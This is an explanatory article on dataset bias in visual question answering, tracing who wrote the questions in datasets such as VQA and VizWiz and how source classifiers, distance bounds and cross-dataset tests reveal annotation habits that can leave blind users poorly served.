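# Dataset bias and the origin of questions in multimodal models: finding the users who are served poorly and the training data behind it

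## Who wrote the questions that multimodal models learn from

A multimodal model takes in more than one kind of input, here images and text. One use of such models is to answer visual questions, which are questions about an accompanying image. The models learn to do this from large collections of questions and answers, and the people who asked those questions did so under very different conditions. For one of the best-known collections, a sighted crowd worker (someone who does small paid tasks online) looked at a photograph and tried to stump a "smart robot" with a question whose answer the worker could already see. For another, a blind person photographed a package with a phone and asked aloud what it was because they could not see it.

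Such conditions lead to dataset bias, which is any regularity that comes from how a dataset was made rather than from the world it should represent. One common source is an annotation habit, a regular way in which writers choose or phrase questions, answers or captions. A model can pick up these habits in training and may then work less well for people who ask questions differently. Anyone checking a model for this problem needs to know who wrote its training questions and what instructions they had.

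### The task and its score

In visual question answering (VQA), a system receives an image and a question in ordinary language and has to produce an answer in ordinary language. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gave the task this form in *VQA*, and most later work uses it. They named helping visually impaired people as one intended use.

Since people disagree about answers, they collected ten for each question, from ten workers who had not asked it. A model's answer then scores

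accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave that answer ÷ 3, 1)

so that an answer counts in full if at least three of the ten annotators gave it. The match has to be exact, apart from capitals, punctuation, articles and the spelling of numbers.

Suppose ten annotators answer the question "What color is the sofa?", and five write "white", three write "tan" and two write "off-white". "White" and "tan" both score 1, "off-white" scores 2/3, and "cream" scores 0, even though it may look reasonable to a person in the room. The published results use a small correction that averages the score over every way of leaving out one annotator. "Tan" then drops to 0.9, because three of the ten rounds leave only two matching answers, and "off-white" drops to 0.6. With the correction, an answer needs four matching annotators to score 1.

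The score measures agreement with brief phrases that a panel of crowd workers wrote. It gives zero both to a harmless synonym and to a wrong answer about a medicine bottle. In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) warned that such error measures may miss what matters to users who cannot check the output themselves.

### How the main datasets came about

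The first version of the VQA dataset, VQA v1, uses photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in them, plus a set of clip-art scenes. Agrawal and colleagues tried three prompts, asking workers for questions that a "toddler", an "alien" or a "smart robot" would have trouble answering. They chose the robot prompt because it produced more diverse and more difficult questions, as *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering* (2016) explains. The final instructions told workers that the robot could already name and locate every object and recognise its colour. Each worker also saw the earlier questions about the same picture and had to write a different one. A worker who followed these instructions would not ask "What is this?" or ask what colour an object is, but nearly 9% of the questions begin with "what color".

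Because askers can see the picture, they ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" about pictures that contain a clock tower, so the question alone gives the answer away. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, built VQA v2 to counter this. They showed workers a question from VQA v1, its answer and 24 images similar to the original, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the new image. For 22% of the questions the workers found no suitable image, often because they needed something rare, such as a banana that is not yellow. VQA v2 balances the answers much better than its predecessor, but it keeps the questions that workers wrote to stump the robot.

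Workers given different instructions wrote different kinds of questions. For *Visual7W*, Zhu, Groth and colleagues (2015) had workers write questions that begin with what, where, when, who, why, how or which, and ruled out yes/no questions. In VQA v1, 38% of the questions about photographs are yes/no questions. Three other workers judged each *Visual7W* question-and-answer pair, and a pair needed at least two favourable votes to pass. "What" questions passed 92% of the time and "why" questions 63%, so the checking shifted the dataset towards questions people can answer at a glance.

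Programs wrote the questions in two more datasets. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016) is a diagnostic test built from computer-rendered images of cubes, spheres and cylinders. A program picks one of 90 question families, fills in the blanks ("How many red things are there?"), and computes the answer from the known contents of the scene. It also discards some questions so that the answers within each family are roughly evenly spread. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applies a similar method to real photographs. Its question engine generates questions from scene graphs, which list the objects in a picture with their attributes and relations.

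People supplied the wording here too. Johnson and colleagues wrote one or two templates for each question family by hand and paid crowd workers to rephrase them. Of the 524 patterns in GQA, Hudson and Manning wrote 250 themselves and derived the other 274 from questions in VQA v1. GQA therefore reuses phrasing from the VQA workers who tried to stump a robot, although no crowd workers wrote its questions.

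VizWiz began instead as a phone application that let blind people take a picture, record a spoken question and get an answer. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) turned these requests into a public dataset. The application had gathered 72,205 questions over four years, and the users who asked 48,169 of them had agreed to share them anonymously. Crowd workers transcribed the recordings, which removed the users' voices. Reviewers then removed 7,477 entries whose questions had fewer than two words, and about as many others, most of which threatened someone's privacy. Crowd workers wrote ten new answers for each of the 31,173 remaining questions, and could also reply that the image was unsuitable or the question unanswerable.

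The most common question in VizWiz is "What is this?". Some questions open with "Hi" or "Okay", and others are missing their beginning because the person started speaking before the recording started. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the workers' answers were that the picture did not allow an answer, because it was blurred or dark, a finger covered the lens, or the object was out of frame. The median question is five words long, much as in the other datasets, but the answers differ. Only 824 of the 3,000 most frequent answers in VizWiz are also among the 3,000 most frequent in VQA v2.

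VizWiz has dataset bias too. The privacy filter removed addressed mail, prescriptions and financial statements, which a blind person may well need someone to read out, so the public set probably under-represents them. Sighted people gave the reference answers after seeing the photograph, with no input from the blind person who asked. A model's scores on VizWiz and VQA v1 are also not directly comparable. For roughly 12% of VizWiz questions, fewer than three workers gave the same answer, so no reply could earn full credit. Humans reach 75% on VizWiz, against 83% on VQA v1.

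| Dataset | Who worded the questions | Could the asker see the image? | Size | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v1 | Crowd workers, to stump a "smart robot" | Yes | 614,163 questions on photographs, 150,000 on clip art | Agrawal and colleagues |
| VQA v2 | The same workers; others added new images | Yes, the original image | About 1.1 million image-question pairs | Goyal and colleagues |
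| Visual7W | Crowd workers, with seven question words | Yes | 327,939 question-answer pairs | Zhu and colleagues |
| GQA | A program, from 524 patterns | The program read a scene graph | 22 million questions, 1.7 million after balancing | Hudson and Manning |
| CLEVR | A program, from 90 question families | The program read a scene graph | About 1 million questions | Johnson and colleagues |
| VizWiz | Blind people, speaking into a phone | No | 31,173 questions | Gurari and colleagues |

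### Web captions and the training mix of 2025 and 2026

A multimodal model usually trains on captions before it trains on many questions. Collections such as LAION and Wukong pair images from the web with their accompanying text, often the alt text, which a web page's author writes for readers who cannot see the picture. *GPIC* (2026), which presents a corpus for training image generators, describes alt text as often missing, noisy or only weakly related to the image, and replaces it with model-generated captions.

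Developers of question-answering models now do much the same. *AndesVL Technical Report* (2025) describes a mix of about 116 million samples in which the model saw the original caption half of the time and a rewritten one the other half. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes captioning web images, with mostly Chinese and English text, using a captioning version of an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) used captions from the same older model for multimodal training and kept the original alt text only for the image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers. The captions in GPIC come from a Qwen3-VL model. One family of models therefore supplied the wording in three separate projects. Its way of describing a picture is an annotation habit, like a crowd worker's, but it appears across far more images.

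The origin of questions has become harder to trace since 2016, when a researcher could train a model on VQA v2 and know who had written every question in it. For *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) merged more than 200 public datasets into 24 million samples and converted them all into conversations, with a language model's help. They randomised the phrasing of questions ("What is...", "Can you identify...") so that they would sound less like templates. They also wrapped existing captions in requests such as "Describe this image" and turned annotations of object positions into yes/no questions, so many of the questions were never asked by a person. Translation makes the origin harder still to trace. The training data described in *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) includes English material that the developers translated into languages such as Arabic, Japanese and Korean, so a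 Japanese question there may record what an English-speaking annotator thought worth asking.

People still write some of the questions. For *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 140,000 questions about videos from human annotators. A language model drafted each answer from a caption, without the video, and the annotator accepted the draft or had the model revise it. A language model also wrote another million question-answer pairs from captions and video metadata. The team's instructions asked for specific, fine-grained questions and discouraged "overly generic prompts", which would probably exclude the most common question in VizWiz. Clark and colleagues released their data, so others can look for gaps like this one. The developers of many of the strongest models do not disclose theirs.

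### What "origin" and "recognition" can mean

With material this mixed, the origin of a question can mean the dataset it came from, the kind of person who asked it, or the training examples behind the model's answer to it. People who investigate bias often switch between these meanings, though each requires different evidence.

The dataset a question came from is the easiest to establish, at least where a developer keeps records, as Wiedmann and colleagues do for each of their sources. But the dataset does not always identify who wrote the question. Some GQA questions, for example, use patterns that VQA v1 workers first phrased. In VizWiz, the dataset does identify the kind of asker, because all the askers used an application for blind people. They also all used a phone camera and a microphone. A source classifier, which is a model trained to predict which dataset or kind of asker an example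 came from, could therefore tell VizWiz from VQA v2 by blur and clipped sentences alone. High accuracy would not by itself show that blind people want to know different things.

The training examples that influence an answer may not come from people like the user who asked. When a blind user asks about a soup tin, the model's reply may depend little on VizWiz and heavily on captions of tins that shops photographed for sale. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output, and neither a dataset label nor knowledge of the asker can replace it.

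"Recognition" is similarly ambiguous. A developer who promises that a model will recognise blind users may mean that it will handle their images and questions correctly. That would solve a problem Guo and colleagues describe: most object-recognition systems learn from photographs that sighted people took, often for social media, and they often make more errors on pictures that are blurred, poorly framed or taken from unusual angles. To handle such a picture correctly, a model must also indicate when the picture does not show the answer.

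The developer may also mean that the model detects who the user is. Guo and colleagues also discuss such systems, which infer a person's age, gender or emotional state from a face, a voice or a piece of writing, and they expect many of them to fail for people with disabilities. A model can have either ability without the other. It can read a blurred label without detecting that the photographer is blind, or it can infer blindness from the blur and still misread the label, so that the user loses some privacy without getting any help.

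### Two kinds of harm

*Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit for assessing fairness, says a quality-of-service harm can occur when a system works less well for one person than for another, even if it withholds no opportunity or resource. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) counts the extra work some groups have to do to get the same result as this kind of harm. A blind user who has to photograph a milk carton four times before the model finds the date is harmed in this way even if the fourth answer is right, and an accuracy score that counts only the last photograph would miss it.

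A system causes representational harm when it portrays a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, or treats it as if it did not exist. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) argues that computer vision systems are more prone to this than to unfair allocation, because they seldom decide who gets a job or a loan but do affect what people believe about one another. One of its examples is an image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men. In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) distinguish a system's behaviour from its effect in the world, and define the harm as the effect, which is to entrench a harmful social hierarchy. On their account, a stereotype need not be hostile, and praising disabled people as inspiring for doing ordinary things counts as one.

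The two harms need different tests. A group gap, the difference in a model's accuracy between two groups of users or two types of question, can reveal a quality-of-service harm. It would not reveal the harm in a model that reads labels equally well for everyone but describes each person with a white cane as helpless. A group gap also does not show what caused it. Fairlearn defines unfairness by its impact on people, not by its cause or intent, so a gap can count as a harm before anyone has traced it to the training data.

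## Testing whether a question reveals its source

An auditor can look for dataset bias before running any multimodal model. The auditor takes examples from two or more datasets and trains a source classifier to predict which dataset each example came from. If the datasets were samples from the same population, the classifier could only guess. Accuracy well above chance means that the way people made each dataset has created detectable differences between the examples.

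### The game "Name That Dataset"

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, introduced this test as a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 12 image collections that researchers used for object recognition at the time, drew 1,000 training images from each, and trained a simple linear classifier to name the collection. The best version was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

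Part of this is unsurprising, since some collections held city streets and others held single objects on plain backgrounds. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five of the collections. The classifier still named the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had a high share of racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe. Removing a known difference and repeating the test is probably the most useful part of their method, because the first accuracy usually has an uninteresting explanation.

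For visual questions the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw the same number of examples from each dataset, so that the accuracy of guessing is 50% for two datasets, 33.3% for three, and so on.
2. Set some examples aside for testing. All questions about one picture should stay on the same side of this split, or the classifier may simply remember the picture.
3. Convert the image, the question and the answers into numbers, train the classifier on all of them together, and score it on the test examples.
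4. Repeat with the image alone, the question alone and the answer alone, and then with combinations, to find out which component gives the source away.
5. Remove any difference that is already obvious, such as a type of question that only one dataset contains, and repeat.

*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) includes a control that is easy to copy. Liu and He split a single image collection at random into three pretend datasets and ran the test on them. With up to 10,000 images per set, a network could memorise which set each training image belonged to and score 100% on those images. On new images it scored about 33%, which is chance. An auditor who scores much better than chance on new examples from such a random split has made a mistake, most likely by letting test examples into the training set.

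### VQA v1 against Visual7W

Chao, Hu and Sha (2018) ran the most detailed version of the test for visual questions in *Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Visual Question Answering*. They compared the multiple-choice versions of VQA v1 and Visual7W, which give each question a correct answer and some wrong ones. From each dataset they drew 40,000 examples for training, 5,000 for tuning and 20,000 for testing. A standard image network turned each picture into a list of numbers. For text, they used word2vec, an older method of representing words as numbers, and averaged the vectors of the individual words, which discards word order. The classifier was a small neural network with one hidden layer.

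Guessing would give 50% in every row below.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy | Accuracy without yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 52.3% | – |
| Question | 76.3% | 69.7% |
| Correct answer | 74.7% | – |
| Wrong options | 95.8% | – |
| Question and correct answer | 79.8% | 73.8% |
| Question and wrong options | 97.5% | – |
| Correct answer and wrong options | 97.4% | – |
| All text | 97.5% | 96.9% |

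The images reveal almost nothing about which dataset a question came from because both datasets use photographs from COCO. Zhang, Maidment and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-robust VQA with diverse datasets and methods but no target labels*, point out that every dataset Chao and colleagues studied uses COCO images. The 52.3% therefore applies only to these two datasets, and an auditor should not assume that images will reveal as little elsewhere.

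The questions do reveal their source. One likely cue is the yes/no questions, which make up about 38% of VQA v1 and almost none of Visual7W. A classifier that only detected yes/no questions would be right on nearly all of Visual7W and 38% of VQA v1, or about 69% overall (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.38). That is most of the way from chance (50%) to the 76.3% that Chao and colleagues' classifier reached with all the questions. But when they removed the yes/no questions and retrained it, it still reached 69.7%. The remaining questions also differ in wording, and the classifier had been using several overlapping cues, so the 6.6-point drop understates how much the yes/no questions reveal by themselves.

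The wrong options give the highest figure for any single component because the two datasets produced them differently. People wrote all three wrong options for each Visual7W question. VQA v1 has 17 per question, of which people generally wrote three, while four were randomly sampled and ten came from a fixed list of very common answers. Chao and colleagues sampled three of the 17 to make the datasets comparable, so most of the VQA v1 wrong options the classifier was given had been produced automatically. This difference has no bearing on what people wanted to know about a picture. A model that answers in its own words gets no wrong options, so the 79.8% for questions with their correct answers is more relevant to it than the 97.5% for all text.

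### From accuracy to a distance between datasets

An accuracy can be turned into a statement about the datasets themselves. Let P be the distribution of examples in the first dataset and Q the distribution in the second, and suppose that a test example is equally likely to come from either. Any classifier amounts to a set A of examples that it assigns to the first dataset. It is right when an example from P falls inside A or an example from Q falls outside it, so its accuracy is

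a = ½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A))

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest value that P(A) − Q(A) can take for any set A. No classifier can exceed that value, so

total variation distance ≥ 2a − 1

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no example in common, and one minus the distance is the share that overlaps. For the questions of VQA v1 and Visual7W, an accuracy of 76.3% means the distance is at least 0.53, so at most 47% of the two distributions overlaps. This lower bound falls to 0.39 without the yes/no questions. With all the text, the accuracy is 97.5% and the bound is 0.95. For images, the bound is only 0.05.

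These figures are lower bounds on how well the datasets can be told apart. A better classifier might find differences that are lost when word vectors are averaged, so a low accuracy does not prove that two datasets are alike. With 40,000 test examples, the sampling error is about half a percentage point, so even 52.3% is probably not due to luck.

A trivial difference can also produce a large distance. If every question in one dataset ended with a question mark and no question in the other did, the distance would be 1, even if both groups of people had asked about the same things.

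A model's accuracy on P and its accuracy on Q can differ by at most this same total variation distance, measured over full examples, including images and answers. A small distance therefore guarantees a small difference in accuracy, but a large distance only allows a large difference, so the auditor still has to measure the actual difference.

With more than two sources, raw accuracies are hard to compare, because the level of guessing changes. A simple correction is to subtract the accuracy of guessing and divide by the most that anyone could gain over it. With K equally likely sources, the corrected score is

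(a − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

which equals 2a − 1 when K is 2. For larger K it is a lower bound on how far the datasets lie, on average, from a pool of all of them, as a fraction of the greatest possible distance. The 39% that Torralba and Efros obtained for 12 collections comes to 0.33 on this scale.

### What a model loses when it moves to another dataset

Torralba and Efros also measured how much the differences between collections affect a classifier's performance. They trained each classifier on one collection to find images that contain a car, and scored it by average precision, which rewards ranking true examples above false ones. The classifiers averaged 53.4% on their own collections and 27.5% on the others. This comparison is flawed because some collections are easier than others, which also affects the scores. For example, a classifier trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7% on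 ImageNet and an average of 33.9% on the other collections.

A fairer comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes only the training data. Chao and colleagues did this with Visual7W and VQA v1, leaving out the yes/no questions in VQA v1. They repeated it on revised versions of the datasets in which a single automatic procedure had produced six wrong options for every question.

| Test set | Wrong options | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset | Loss in points |
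|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual7W | Original | 65.7% | 53.4% | 12.3 |
| VQA v1 without yes/no | Original | 55.6% | 28.1% | 27.5 |
| Visual7W | Revised | 52.0% | 46.1% | 5.9 |
| VQA v1 without yes/no | Revised | 53.7% | 45.6% | 8.1 |

Moving a model from Visual7W to VQA v1 halved its accuracy when the datasets kept their original answer options. Most of that loss disappeared once the wrong options in both datasets were produced in the same way. The models had evidently learned how people or programs produced wrong answers in one dataset, and that knowledge was useless or misleading in the other. The remaining losses of six and eight points better indicate how much differences in questions and correct answers reduce accuracy. More elaborate models had the same problem. With the original options, the accuracy of a network that uses the question to select which part of the image to focus on fell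 from 58.5% to 27.5% when it was moved from Visual7W to VQA v1.

Some of the loss comes from gaps in the training data. VQA v1 contains few questions that begin with "when". With the original answer options, a model trained on VQA v1 correctly answered 41.8% of the "when" questions in Visual7W, compared with 80.3% for a model trained on Visual7W.

Training on a different dataset does not always lower accuracy, however. Chao and colleagues trained a model on Visual Genome, a larger dataset that resembles Visual7W in how it was made. With the revised options, it scored 58.1% on Visual7W, compared with 52.0% for the model trained on Visual7W. The additional examples apparently helped more than an exact match between training and test data. In COCO-QA, by contrast, a program generated the questions from image captions, and a model trained on that dataset scored only 30.1% on Visual7W, against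 14.3% for guessing.

Each of these models learned from a single dataset, which was normal in 2018. A current model trained on hundreds of merged datasets has been trained on many styles of question, so there is no reason to expect equally large losses. It can still lack a kind of question that is rare or absent in all of those datasets, as the VQA v1 model lacked "when" questions.

### Telling sighted, blind and computer askers apart

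The questions in VQA v1 and Visual7W all came from sighted crowd workers and differed because of the instructions the workers were given. In *Dataset bias*, Das, Anjum and Gurari (2019) extended the test to different kinds of asker, using three popular datasets with visual questions from sighted people, blind people and computers. They showed that algorithms can learn the bias of each dataset and use it to determine where a new visual question came from.

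In the study by Das and colleagues, the questions from each kind of asker came from a separate dataset. The algorithms may therefore have recognised how a dataset was made rather than who was asking, as already noted for VizWiz. The result does not show whether a blind person who types a question into some other application would be recognisable.

Zhang and colleagues confirm that visual question datasets can differ greatly in several respects at once. They compared nine datasets, including VizWiz, GQA, CLEVR and both versions of VQA, without training a source classifier. They drew 10,000 images and 10,000 questions from each and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy between datasets, which is based on a measure of how similar any two examples are. Its square is the average similarity within the first dataset, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity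 between them. If the datasets match, the result is close to zero.

They found large differences in both images and questions. They compared the questions by meaning, using a language model's representation of each sentence, and by grammar, using 20 simple features such as length and the number of pronouns. Measuring the two separately is useful for an audit because if two groups of askers differ in grammar but hardly in meaning, they probably want the same information and phrase their requests differently.

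To study the askers themselves, an auditor needs data in which the asker and the application vary independently. One way to get it is to give blind and sighted people the same phone application and task, then run the source test on their questions. Another is to train the classifier on one pair of datasets, one from blind and one from sighted askers, and test it on a second such pair that other researchers collected by other means. If accuracy falls to chance on the second pair, the classifier had learned to recognise the applications.

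Zhang and colleagues used a third approach to study models, and it would work here too. They had a language model paraphrase a dataset's questions without changing the images or answers, and separately changed the visual style of the images without changing the questions. If a source classifier loses most of its accuracy when the questions are paraphrased, it was relying on their wording.

### Content or traces of processing

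High accuracy can mislead, as a dispute about image collections shows. Liu and He updated "Name That Dataset" using three very large collections that are far more varied than those of 2011: YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which contain images from across the web. After training on a million images from each, a modern network identified the right collection 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty researchers who could browse the labelled images for as long as they liked averaged 45.4%.

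Liu and He tested whether the network was relying on low-level traces, such as those left by image compression. They damaged all the training and test images and retrained the network. Accuracy was still 80.2% after strong changes to the colours, 78.1% after heavy blurring and 68.4% after shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network used more than these traces, but wrote that the concrete forms of the bias "remain largely unclear".

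*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) suggests that Liu and He's networks could identify an image's collection from traces of resizing rather than by understanding the picture. One network had only about 7,000 adjustable parameters and still reached 72.4%. It seemed odd that such a small network could beat human experts by understanding the pictures. Saleknia and Sabokrou noticed that the collections store images at different typical sizes. Before training, software resizes every image to the same dimensions, which leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size.

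To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated meaningless textures and gave them to networks trained to identify which of the three collections an image came from. Of 1,000 textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, three networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a size typical of CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. The textures had no content, so the networks must have responded to something related to size. In another experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank all images to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged them, to blur the traces of the original size. Accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%.

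They also trained networks on what resizing removes. They shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels, restored it to its old size and kept only the difference from the original. The networks identified the collection from these differences alone 88% to 89% of the time, slightly more often than from the pictures themselves. However, an image that was already smaller than 224 pixels loses almost nothing in the process, so its difference picture is nearly blank and reveals the size directly. The experiment therefore shows that size is enough to identify a collection, but not that a network relies on size when it has the whole picture. The textures are better evidence for that.

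Saleknia and Sabokrou measured differences in content without training on the source labels. They used DINOv2, a network trained to give similar representations to different crops and versions of the same picture, and an algorithm that sorted the images into three groups by similarity. They matched the groups to the collections in whichever way fitted best. The match was right for 46.95% of images, which they describe as near chance. The same method recovered the ten object types of CIFAR-10, a standard test set, with 81.8% accuracy, so it can detect large differences in content.

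Their explanation accounts for much of Liu and He's result, but "near chance" understates the accuracy of 46.95%, which is almost 14 points above guessing. On the corrected scale, it is 0.20, compared with 0.77 for Liu and He's 84.7%. Saleknia and Sabokrou themselves found clear themes in the images that the method had grouped correctly: people and indoor scenes for CC, products and logos for DataComp, and landscapes and streets for YFCC. Grouping by similarity also finds only the broadest divisions, so it can miss smaller differences in content that run across them.

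A simple classifier trained on source labels, using the same DINOv2 representations, reached 66.91% accuracy. That figure probably overstates the accuracy possible from content alone, since Saleknia and Sabokrou showed that such a classifier can still detect changes in resolution. The true value may lie between the two figures, though neither is a strict limit.

### How far the criticism applies to questions

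Saleknia and Sabokrou restrict their argument to large collections of natural images. Their finding about resolution has no counterpart in the comparison of VQA v1 with Visual7W, because words have no resolution and the photographs in both datasets came from the same source. The image classifier scored close to chance. Chao and colleagues used averaged word vectors, which do not encode layout or word order, so the 76.3% score for questions must reflect which words people used and how often.

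A source classifier uses whatever separates the labels, including traces of text processing such as a transcriber's spelling, a clipped first word or a stock opening phrase that conversion software added. The wrong options in VQA v1, for example, produced an accuracy of 95.8% for reasons unrelated to how people ask about pictures. An auditor should standardise the spelling, remove greetings and added phrases, restrict the comparison to question types that both datasets contain, and run the test again after each change.

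The criticism still applies fully to images from different kinds of asker. VizWiz pictures come from phones and COCO pictures from the web, so they may well differ in size and compression. A classifier might therefore tell them apart from the image alone without learning anything about how blind people take photographs. A sensible first check would be to resize all pictures through the same small intermediate size, as Saleknia and Sabokrou did.

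Their remedy, sorting examples by meaning, suits questions less well than images. It deliberately ignores surface features, which is reasonable for images because the size at which a website stored a photograph doesn't matter. With questions, the wording can matter. "What's this say?" and "What is written on the label?" mean nearly the same thing, so a method that compares meanings would group them together. But if a model answers the second correctly and fails on the first, the difference in phrasing matters a great deal to the person who asked the first. Grouping questions by meaning is therefore useful alongside a source classifier, to separate what people ask about from how they ask, but it cannot replace one.

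### Text that AI models wrote

Because training data contains so much model-written text, the source an auditor wants to identify may be another model. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, adapted the test to identify models. They gave the same prompts to five chat models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), collected 11,000 answers from each, and trained a classifier on 10,000 from each. On the remaining answers, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

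Much of the signal is in the vocabulary. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each answer, the classifier's accuracy hardly fell. They also tried to suppress superficial differences between four smaller models, which the classifier could tell apart 96.3% of the time. Accuracy fell to 93.0% when they asked these models for a single short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type. After another language model rephrased or translated the answers, the classifier was still right more than 90% of the time. The classifiers were also 88% to 99% accurate on answers to quite different sets of prompts, so they probably had not merely learned the topics.

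Related models are harder to tell apart. Accuracy was 59.8% among four sizes of Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A simple classifier identified which model family had produced a text 80.4% of the time, but identified the individual model only 49.6% of the time. The families also differed in the subjects they produced most often. Qwen models, for instance, produced many multiple-choice exam questions, possibly because their training data contained a lot of them.

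The marks seem to be fainter when a model edits existing text, and they may be getting fainter in newer models. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from four companies rewrite 2,000 research abstracts from 2022, before ChatGPT existed. They then trained classifiers to tell apart the rewrites of either two models or all four. With one classifier and a detailed editing prompt, accuracy ranged from 76.9% to 95.3% for older models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and from 63.0% to 90.4% for newer models, the latest from December 2025.

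The lower figures do not contradict the earlier result, because an editor has less freedom than a writer and Geng and colleagues had far fewer training examples than Sun and colleagues. The drop from older to newer models is more interesting because the task and the classifier stayed the same. One possible reason is that the newer models' versions shared more words with the original abstracts, leaving less of the models' own style to detect.

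None of these experiments used visual questions. A five-word question gives a classifier much less information than an abstract or a chat answer, but it may still give some, since Sun and colleagues could identify the chat model about half the time from the first word or word fragment of its answer. To find out which model wrote a dataset's questions, an auditor would have to generate questions about the same images with each candidate model and train a classifier on them. The results so far suggest that the classifier would identify a family such as Qwen more reliably than a particular version.

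If a model has rephrased questions from both blind and sighted people, they all take on its vocabulary, and a source classifier may find the two groups' questions more alike than the originals were. Model habits survive rephrasing, which suggests that human habits might too, but testing this would require comparing the same questions before and after the rewrite. Sun and colleagues also found that a model trained on another model's text can inherit its habits, so the style that a classifier detects in a training set may come from a model that nobody used directly to write it.

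## Testing whether a model answers from the habits of its data

A source classifier can show that two sets of questions differ, but not whether a multimodal model uses the difference. If most questions of one form have the same answer in the training data, a model can reduce its training error by giving that answer whenever the form appears, whatever is in the image. The annotation habit then becomes a shortcut, a rule that works on data made the same way but may fail on other data.

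Goyal and colleagues counted the answers in VQA v1 and found that a question's opening words often predict its answer. "Tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", "2" for 39% of those that begin "How many", and "yes" for 98% of those that begin "Is there a clock". A program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without reading further, scores 87% on those questions.

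The rates of "yes" were high because the askers could see the pictures. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016) reduced this bias in *Visual Dialog* by hiding the picture from the asker. They paired two crowd workers in a live chat. One saw only a one-line caption and asked questions to learn more about the scene, and the other saw the photograph and answered. The askers asked more general questions, such as whether the scene was indoors, and some of the answers were "I can't tell". These askers were in a position closer to a blind person's, although they had a caption to start from and no practical need for the answer.

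To test how well a model could do with such rules alone, Goyal and colleagues trained a network on the questions and answers of VQA v1 without the images. It scored 48.2%, compared with 27.4% for always answering "yes" and 60.4% for the best model that also had the images. To solve this problem, the answers have to vary for each wording of a question, which was the aim of the paired images in VQA v2. Balancing "yes" and "no" over the whole dataset would not have been enough, because "yes" could still be the answer to nearly every question about clocks.

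Shortcuts that depend on wording favour people who phrase questions as the annotators did. *Visual Question Answering* (2016) describes a test in which a leading model of the time had to name the sport in a photograph. The model did dramatically better when asked "What are they playing?" than when asked "What are they doing?", and better still when asked "What sport are they playing?" A blind person who wants to know what is going on cannot supply the word "sport" the way someone who has seen the tennis court can.

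### Models that learn their annotators

Research on text alone had found the same problem. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For a dataset called SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one new sentence of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. Although the classifier could not compare the two sentences, it was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it was right 52% to 54% of the time, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

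The workers took shortcuts when writing each kind of sentence. To contradict a caption, they often wrote "nobody", "no" or "never". To write something that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose, which made these sentences longer. To write something that must be true, they replaced "dog" with "animal". The instructions probably encouraged some of this. The SNLI guidelines use the example of two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as a sentence that must be true and one that adds "to catch a stick" as a sentence that might be true. "Animal" and "outdoors" were among the five words that most strongly indicated a sentence that must be true.

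Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test questions into those their classifier had answered correctly and those it had not. The best of three full models, which read both sentences, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. This suggests, but does not prove, that the full models used the same cues. Some cues reflect real knowledge, such as that a dog is an animal, so questions containing them may also be easier for a model that reads both sentences properly.

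Habits also differ from one annotator to another. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, in which a few workers had written most of the examples. Adding the worker's identity to each example raised a language model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. A rise of 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA could have been chance.

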